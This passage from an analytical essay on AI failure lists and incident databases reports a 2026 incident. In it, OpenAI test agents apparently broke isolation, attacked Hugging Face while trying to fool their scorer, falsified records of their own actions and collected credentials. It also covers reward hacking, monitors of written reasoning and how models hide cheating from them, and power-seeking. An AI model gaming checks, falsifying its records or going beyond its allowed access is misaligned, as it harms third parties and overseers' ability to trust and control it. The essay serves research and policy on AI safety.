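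OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined in an attack on Hugging Face.

METR found that most of the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to learn enough about their test's scorer to fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but from reading the published description of ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had never included this check in its version of the scorer, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier, and the break-in did not improve their scores. At first it had seemed that the agents were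 looking for the answers to the test, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, along with a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents that searched for solutions online. Both motives probably played a part, since OpenAI describes agents that kept attacking long after they had the answer. Neither account is complete. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published.

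OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that one of the runs behind the main model contained increasing amounts of complicated cheating, which the training then reinforced. This is direct evidence that developers train broad systems in a way that rewards exploits. It is less clear evidence about general AI, since nobody claims that these agents could work across domains as a person can. They were still far more general than anything in Krakovna's spreadsheet.

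### How far it was from a catastrophe

Nobody was hurt. The agents gained administrator access to parts of both companies' systems and copied a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. The harm was not society-wide or, as far as anyone has reported, irreversible.

But nobody stopped the agents quickly. The larger intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th without knowing who was responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off only on the 19th, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI then began to shut the tests down.

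A precursor analyst like those at the NRC would ask which safeguards had failed and which were left. The barriers separating the agents from the internet and from each other failed, and so did OpenAI's follow-up of the early signs. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. However, people could still switch the agents off, and the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not the people in charge.

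The second of these is not very comforting, because the agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. They were meant to mislead the scorer, but investigators have to rely on the same records.

Some agents refused to take part. One concluded that the attack was "clearly unethical", and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that nearly all the agents active on the message board on the afternoon of 11 July took part, so the 500 or so that never joined the attack did not all refuse.

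*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) had explained why specification gaming might never cause a disaster. The flaw in the objective would have to be subtle enough that people still used the system where the stakes were high, yet large enough to do enormous damage once they did. The break-in happened during a test, so it didn't have to meet all of these conditions. But the agents still needed a target outside the test that was worth attacking and poorly defended, and what they got from it was useless to them. The claim that some exploit will be catastrophic is therefore still a forecast, though it can now start from a real incident.

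### Whether developers can close the loopholes

An obvious reply is that developers find loopholes and fix them, and OpenAI has some evidence for this. After the break-in, it built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold if the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI now also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or in tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task is broken, which addresses the impossible tasks that led to most of the July discussions.

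A hundredfold drop in the rate is a large improvement, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so a rare behaviour could still turn up. Rogero concludes that the field has no remedy that keeps working as models improve. Most researchers agree that tests with fewer loopholes lead to less cheating. But when the Qwen team blocked one route its agents had used to find answers, the agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

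Penalising a model in training whenever a monitoring model catches it cheating may make the problem worse, because this rewards cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model trained this way may keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its written reasoning. METR therefore recommends that developers use the monitor to find the loophole and then fix the scoring, instead of punishing the model. Ofria similarly fixed his digital organisms by changing how he measured replication.

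Fixing an exploit afterward doesn't help if it does irreversible damage the first time, so optimists and pessimists disagree largely about whether small exploits will always come first. In Pan's traffic simulations, the smaller networks showed no such early exploits.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

A more theoretical objection comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* against assuming that training makes an agent want reward. People sometimes make this assumption and go on to imagine a very capable agent seizing control of its reward and defending it against everyone. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would take the reward and go without the pizza.

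Turner's argument applies to common training methods such as REINFORCE. After an agent in state *s* has taken action *a* and received reward *R*, the algorithm changes the agent's parameters θ by

Δθ = α *R* ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*),

where π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent chooses the action and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. A large reward makes the action more likely next time. The reward is only a multiplier in a formula that somebody else applies to the agent, and the agent need not know that it exists. What grows is whatever tendency produced the action. An agent that got reward for eating pizza might end up liking pizza, and have no interest in the number.

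Much of the recorded cheating fits this account. A model that writes the expected test results into its code may only have learned a trick that worked before. But some evidence counts against it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 on assumptions about what its users wanted and what the grader would reward, and then made the two conflict. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. The agents in the July tests reasoned for days about how to satisfy a scorer, on tasks that some of them knew to be impossible. That is close to preferring the reward without the pizza, though their preference was for a passing score in a test that offered no reward.

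The mechanism argument can hold even if Turner is right, because it only requires systems to exploit flawed objectives, and a learned habit is enough for that. His objection counts against one scenario, in which an AI takes over the world to guarantee its reward forever. A habit of breaking into things when a task is difficult would do harm without that ambition.

### Simulator bugs and real exploits

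Many entries on the lists depend on a bug in a simulator, such as a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. The real world has no simulator bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues blame the designers' false assumptions rather than the bugs themselves, and people make false assumptions about the real world too. In 2020 they gave the hypothetical example of someone who builds a system to manage traffic. The designer might assume that the road network's software has no security holes, and a clever enough agent could discover that it does. In 2026 the agents in OpenAI's tests found previously unknown security holes in the software around them and used them to get out.

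There were real but less dramatic cases before that. Hadshar gives the example of a health-care system in use in 2019 that predicted patients' costs to judge how ill they were. Hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients because these patients had less access to care, so the system rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. The system predicted costs well and had no bug, but its objective was wrong, and it did harm people.

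### Power-seeking

Hadshar's review for AI Impacts also examined the step from a flawed objective to a system that takes control. She looked for evidence that AI systems seek power, which she defined, following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, as actively trying to gain and keep power in ways that the designers did not intend and that arise from problems with the system's objectives. The theoretical case was fairly strong. Money, access and the ability to keep running are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them. Turner and others had proved versions of this for simple mathematical models of agents.

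The evidence from real systems was weak. Hadshar found some demonstrations in toy environments and some language models whose output expressed a wish for power, possibly copied from their training text. She found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world, and called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". She based this partly on interviews with six existential risk researchers, and acknowledged that none of them was a sceptic.

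Krakovna, one of the six, had compiled the best list of examples, but she guessed that her own view rested about 60 per cent on theoretical arguments and 40 per cent on examples. She said she was more or less making the numbers up. She also thought the systems of 2023 were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking.

The evidence has since become stronger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. A few weeks later, the agents in OpenAI's tests ran a large operation without people knowing. OpenAI found that some of them had stopped working on their own tasks and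 were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

On a small scale, this fits the part of Carlsmith's definition about gaining power. It is less clear that the agents tried to keep that power, since most of what they collected served a test that would soon be over, and OpenAI was able to end the operation once it knew about it. Hadshar could not have cited a case like this in 2023, but it still falls well short of the permanent loss of human control that her review was about.

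## What the incident databases took over

Hadshar's 2023 search for evidence of power-seeking drew on a small literature and six interviews. Researchers can now also search the AI Incident Database, whose numbering had passed 1,800 by November 2026, and a few similar collections. These databases descend partly from the failure lists, although their founders intended them for a different purpose.

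### From the timeline to incident 1

In his founding paper for the database, McGregor credits each incident to the person who first submitted a report of it. He credits incident 1, inappropriate videos on YouTube Kids, to Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had put the same failure on their 2016 timeline, describing it as an adult-content filter that let some content through. McGregor credits Catherine Olsson for incident 3, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and for the woman on the side of the bus. The reference list of *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, names both him and Olsson among the database's authors. It also names McGregor twice, so that entry may not have been checked closely.

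Both founding papers use the proverb that people who don't learn from the past have to repeat it, but only McGregor attributes it to the philosopher George Santayana.

Twelve of the sixteen entries on the 2016 timeline have a counterpart among the database's first 52 incidents.

| Entry on the 2016 timeline | Incident number |
|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm | 27 |
| Flash crash | 28 |
| Assistant and the ambulance | 21 (same source, different failure) |
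| Inappropriate email replies | 17 |
| Volkswagen robot | 24 |
| Gorilla labels | 16 |
| Adult-content filter | 1 |
| Reoffending software | 11 and 40 |
| Superweapons in Elite Dangerous | 38 |
| Patrol robot and the child | 51 |
| Fatal Tesla crash | 52 |
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay | 6 |

Any list of AI failures would include Tay and the gorilla labels, so the overlap alone is weak evidence. The footnotes are better evidence. Incident 21 is about a 2016 contest in understanding ambiguous sentences, which most people wouldn't call an incident. Its source is the same MIT Technology Review article that the timeline cites for the ambulance, so somebody probably worked through the timeline's references.

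The numbering is further evidence of this. Incidents 42 to 50 all match entries on Yampolskiy's 2018 timeline, in the same order but with gaps. They are a program that placed married junior doctors badly, the St George's admissions program, an office assistant that kept postponing a meeting, defamatory search suggestions, a faulty smoke alarm, LinkedIn favoring male names, a passport checker that wrongly registered an Asian man's eyes as closed, the beauty contest and the DAO.

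Four entries from 2016 have no counterpart in the incident databases: the General Problem Solver, Eurisko, the phantom objects and AlphaGo's lost game. None of these hurt anybody. But the databases do have counterparts for the three entries that broke the timeline's rule about intended intelligence (the robot, the flash crash and the superweapons).

### New models and a new purpose

Yampolskiy collected failures to predict worse ones, while McGregor collected them so that engineers would stop repeating them. McGregor followed the example of two industries that already collected failures for that purpose.

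In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. McGregor partly credits the shared record of accidents and incidents for the fall in airline deaths per passenger mile, which he puts at 81-fold since 1970. His other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that then held 141,076 software weaknesses. Each weakness has a number, which other organisations use when they rate its danger or write repairs.

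Neither model fits AI very well. An aviation record holds flight data and the findings of expert investigators, while an entry in the AI Incident Database holds mostly newspaper articles. The vulnerability catalogue numbers flaws that a company can fix, but the AI database numbers events, which may have no single flaw behind them. McGregor's example is a social network's translation software, which turned "good morning" into "attack them" and got a user arrested. He wrote that nobody could then prevent such mistakes by technical means, and that a company could only reduce the risk, for instance by labelling the text as machine-translated.

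Yampolskiy and Spellchecker listed only the first occurrence of each failure, but a database meant to prevent repeats has to include them. The editors can also file a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help them match new reports with incidents already on file.

The database also includes deliberate misuse, which the timeline excluded. This fits poorly with the aim of prevention. An engineer who reads about a bus advertisement that fooled a camera can add bus advertisements to the tests, but a fraudster who reads about a successful fake video of Elon Musk has no reason to prevent another. In the entries that Atherton added between November 2025 and January 2026, investment scams with fake celebrities were the largest group, and at least five involved Musk.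 Advertising platforms, banks and the police might still learn something from these entries.

### The definition of an incident

McGregor's preprint of November 2020 loosely describes the database's contents as cases in which intelligent systems caused safety, fairness or other real-world problems, and already counts more than 1,000 reports. The version published in 2021 defines an incident as a case in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused" real-world harm, and presents the same total as the result of applying that definition. So the definition was probably written for a collection that already existed.

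That would explain some odd entries. Incident 62 is a set of bad Christmas carols written by a neural network, and incident 65 is OpenAI's boat in the lagoon. It is hard to find real-world harm in either.

According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the editors now look for an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". These terms have replaced "harm" and "caused". Editors who work from public reports can rarely establish more than this. Saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened.

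### From pathways to entity, intent and timing

Yampolskiy separately influenced how people classify incidents. Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT needed a scheme to sort the hundreds of risks that they had gathered from other papers for *The AI risk repository*. They chose Yampolskiy's table of pathways to dangerous AI, partly because it was simple and partly because other researchers often cited it. In their public spreadsheet, they describe the scheme as "adapted from Yampolskiy (2016)", referring to the conference volume in which the table appeared that year.

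Slattery and colleagues kept the table's two timings and split the cause of the danger in two. One variable recorded whether it lay inside or outside the AI system, and another recorded whether anyone intended it. Three of them tried this on a sample of risks and found "cause" too broad, so they replaced it with the actor responsible. They had filed Yampolskiy's "environment" column under intent, but coders only used it when there was no actor at all, and it moved too. After another trial they cut each variable to two main values and "other":

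- entity: human, AI or other
- intent: intentional, unintentional or other
- timing: before deployment, after deployment or other

The adaptation can distinguish a system that makes a mistake from one that achieves its goal, which the failure lists never did. Yampolskiy's table has a column for systems that become dangerous independently, and the first trial coded these as internal and unintentional. The final version lets a coder mark an AI as acting intentionally, and about half of the risks in the category "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" were coded that way. The argument from a shared mechanism depends on this distinction.

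In April 2025, Simon Mylius's post on the AI Incident Database's *Blog* introduced software that applies the scheme to incidents automatically. The database's *MIT* page gives the software's results for 988 incidents. These results differ a good deal from the figures for risks that people have written about.

| Code | Risks described in documents | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 41% | 71% |
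| Caused by humans | 39% | 28% |
| Intentional | 34% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |

Some of the difference comes from vague documents, since coders had to put between a fifth and a third of the written risks under "other". Even so, only 22 of the 988 incidents happened before deployment. Reporters mostly hear about products that the public uses, and failures inside a company usually remain unknown to outsiders unless the company publishes them.

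### The Tempe crash in the new scheme

The timing of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is easier to code here than in Yampolskiy's table, which does not define deployment. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users have it, not only its developers. Uber's staff ran the test car, so the crash counts as pre-deployment. This is consistent but a little strange, because Herzberg was on a public road and had no part in the test.

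The intent code records only whether somebody expected the outcome. Nobody at Uber expected the car to kill a pedestrian, so the crash counts as unintentional. A company that took a foreseeable risk therefore gets the same code as one that had bad luck, whereas Scott and Yampolskiy tried to separate accidents from negligence.

The entity code is the hardest to assign. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, which suggests "human", but a newspaper report that a self-driving car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle suggests "AI". Slattery and colleagues coded risks as the source presented them, and they acknowledge that a phrase like "the model generates" can attribute a risk to a system when the writer meant its designers. If the software for incidents works in the same way, the code for Tempe depends on which article it is given. This may be one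 reason why the software assigns 71 per cent of incidents to AI.

The crash is coded as unintentional, before deployment, and either human or AI. A prototype vacuum cleaner that scratched a tester's table could get the same codes, since none of the three variables measures harm.

### Several schemes side by side

The AI Incident Database has never had an official classification, partly for political reasons. Its first sponsor was the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and whose board they share with non-profit groups. In his preprint, McGregor recalls that in 2018 a working group there discussed endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but gave up because its members could not agree on whether anyone should improve computer vision for use on people. He therefore let each organisation attach its own taxonomy, and left the incidents without titles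 because companies and campaigners would have argued over the wording.

The incidents now have titles, many of which contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes three applied schemes and makes contributors responsible for their own. The three are MIT's, one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and one called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF).

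The CSET scheme separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. It also separates harm that happened from near misses and from problems that have not yet led to harm. The Tempe case clearly involved tangible harm. Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result, is harder to classify. It is difficult to say which viewer was harmed, though one can argue that the country was.

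GMF records a system's purpose, the methods it used and the technical failures that led to the harm. An annotator marks each item as known or potential and keeps the passage that supports it. In 2019, Scott and Yampolskiy relied on a press report that the Uber car had dismissed Herzberg as a false alarm. Under GMF, they could have marked this as a potential cause, and someone else could have corrected it after the NTSB published its findings.

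GMF applies only to incidents in which something technical failed. A convincing fake video of a finance minister involves no such failure, because it works as the fraudster intended. Paeth and colleagues say that annotators can leave such incidents out, so the scheme most like the failure lists does not apply to much of what the database now collects.

Nobody has published good figures on how much annotators agree. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that better definitions, worked examples and more specific questions reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because people have different cultural and personal experiences. By their count in 2024, annotators had applied the CSET scheme to 214 of more than 750 incidents and the GMF scheme to 188.

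MIT claims that its automatic classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is reassuring only if the experts agree well, and in the small trial of ten incidents they did not agree well on severity. Agreement may be better on the other codes, since it is probably easier to judge whether an event was intentional than how severe it was.

### What the databases inherited

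*From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 paper on who takes responsibility after AI does harm, notes that the AI Incident Database draws primarily on news and trade media, as Yampolskiy's timeline did. The database has many more sources, though. Paeth and colleagues count 96 named submitters and more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, while Yampolskiy relied on his own reading and some contacts on Facebook and Twitter. The database also keeps several accounts of the same event, so readers can see where they conflict, which would have helped with the timeline's entry on superweapons.

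Adding sources does not make a sample representative if they all tend to report the same kind of story. McGregor used the number of reports as a rough measure of interest and thought that the most reported incidents were usually "more damaging, more sensational, or both". The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page now links to charts of which publications report incidents and how long the first report takes to appear. Researchers can use these charts to study the bias, but not to find incidents that no journalist wrote about.

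What counts as AI is as uncertain as it was in 2016. Incident 3 is the Boeing crashes, which killed 346 people. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. It followed a fixed rule and did not learn from data, much like the selling program in the flash crash. Incident 1303 is a false alert that an American earthquake warning system sent to people in Nevada and California in December 2025. Any doubt about whether the Soviet false alarm was an AI failure applies to this alert as well.

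The entries are also no easier to compare, because each incident gets one number regardless of how much harm it did. Atherton's batch from the winter of 2025 to 2026 includes an investment fraud that took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedes, and sexual images, apparently made with AI, of at least 400 minors at a school in Mexico. It also includes a robotaxi that ran over a cat and a prankster who ordered 18,000 cups of water from an automated Taco Bell.

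Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty in counting incidents from an editor's point of view. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The editors can't tell exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and they could have counted one incident or thousands. A regulator's investigation of Tesla crashes may group a dozen accidents without enough detail to tell them apart. Russian disinformation campaigns run for years and change over time, but journalists often describe them as a single story.

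Even careful users confuse reports with incidents. *The AI risk repository* puts the number of real-world cases of harm or near harm in the database at over 3,000. Paeth and colleagues count about that many reports, but only about a quarter as many incidents.

### AIAAIC and the OECD

Another collection, the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began as a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. Because its name covers algorithms, automation and controversies, its editors don't have to decide whether a program counts as AI or whether a public controversy involved any harm. People who use the data have to make those decisions themselves. Raji and colleagues, who used it for their study of products that didn't work, had to discard most of the cases.

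In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard, as in the OECD's monitor, has not led to harm. The OECD also defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. This is probably the closest term to catastrophic failure in any official vocabulary for incidents.

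The AI Incident Database defines incidents differently from the OECD. When an Uber test car ran red lights in San Francisco in 2016 and hit nobody, the database's editors recorded it as incident 8 because the car would have hurt somebody in slightly different circumstances. The OECD would presumably call it a hazard. Incident counts from the two collections therefore aren't directly comparable, and the OECD's automatic collection of cases from the news makes comparison harder. The database has a separate category, "issues", for harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the standard term and planned to align their "issues" with it.

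### Could the databases show a catastrophe coming?

Atherton wrote that the dominant threat pattern in his winter batch of 108 incidents "should not be thought of as 'superintelligence.'" He proposed "industrialized plausibility" instead, meaning cheap realistic fakes, wide distribution and weak checking. That description of the incidents is hard to dispute, but it is weaker as evidence about superintelligence, because the batch could not have included a system that existed only in a laboratory or did not exist yet.

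The automatic codes put 261 of the 988 incidents in the category for AI safety, failures and limitations, and 253 of those are cases of poor capability or robustness. Only eight incidents fall in the rest of the category, which includes AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities and AI that nobody can interpret. The first two of these account for 11 per cent of the risks in the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed.

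The figures could mean that researchers worry about things that don't happen, or that such things happen where reporters can't see them. If each dangerous event inside a laboratory had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the press, there would be an even chance that the database had none of them after 69 events, because 0.99<sup>69</sup> is about 0.5.

The Soviet false alarm shows that even the most serious incidents can be missing from the public record for years. In September 1983, a computer reported an American attack, and Petrov judged the report to be false. The public learned of this only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so an incident database kept in Moscow in 1985 would have had no entry for it.

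Many findings that bear on the argument from a shared mechanism do not qualify as incidents. When METR watched o3 replace a scoring function with one that always gave full marks, nobody was harmed or nearly harmed, so an editor could file it as an issue at most. The editors have accepted some cases that come closer, such as incident 1263, in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code for largely automated espionage. But a person directed that operation, so a coder would probably file it under misuse.

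The categories also lag behind events. Slattery and colleagues have added a category for risks from several AI systems acting together, which would fit the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test, but the AI Incident Database uses a version of their scheme without it.

I expect these databases to give some warning of dangers that grow through public accidents. If software that balances power grids began to fail in one town after another, the local papers would report it and a careful reader might notice the pattern. The databases would probably give little warning of a system that behaves well in public and badly in a test, which is the danger Bostrom worries about.

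### What developers must now report

Compulsory reports could fill part of the gap, since a company knows things that journalists don't. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of fundamental rights. These reports cover more than the press does, but they are still required only after harm has happened.

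OpenAI and several competitors signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The code counts a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company as a cybersecurity breach. Few other reporting rules cover a step towards losing control of a system before anyone is hurt. If the code covers tests inside a company, OpenAI would have had five days to report the attack on Hugging Face after learning that its own models were responsible.

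California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
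- a catastrophic risk, which the law puts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage from one incident, results in actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, and it exempts tests designed to bring out such deception.

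The July break-in is a hard case for this law. Nobody was hurt, so the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. The agents did falsify records, and the exception may not cover this because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the records were meant to mislead an automatic scorer, not OpenAI, and lawyers could dispute whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause would clearly cover an AI that deliberately and skillfully deceived its developers, but that AI would be the least likely to appear in a report.

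Paeth and colleagues expect gaps in incident reports under any reporting law, because developers may not have logged what a system did, or someone may have destroyed or corrupted the logs. They were thinking of tampering by people, but in the July tests the agents tampered with the records.

California's law also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are closer to what a precursor analyst would want, because they don't depend on anything having gone wrong. But both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of the incidents, but the data will be anonymised and combined, so McGregor's engineer won't be able to find the one case that resembles the system they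 are working on.
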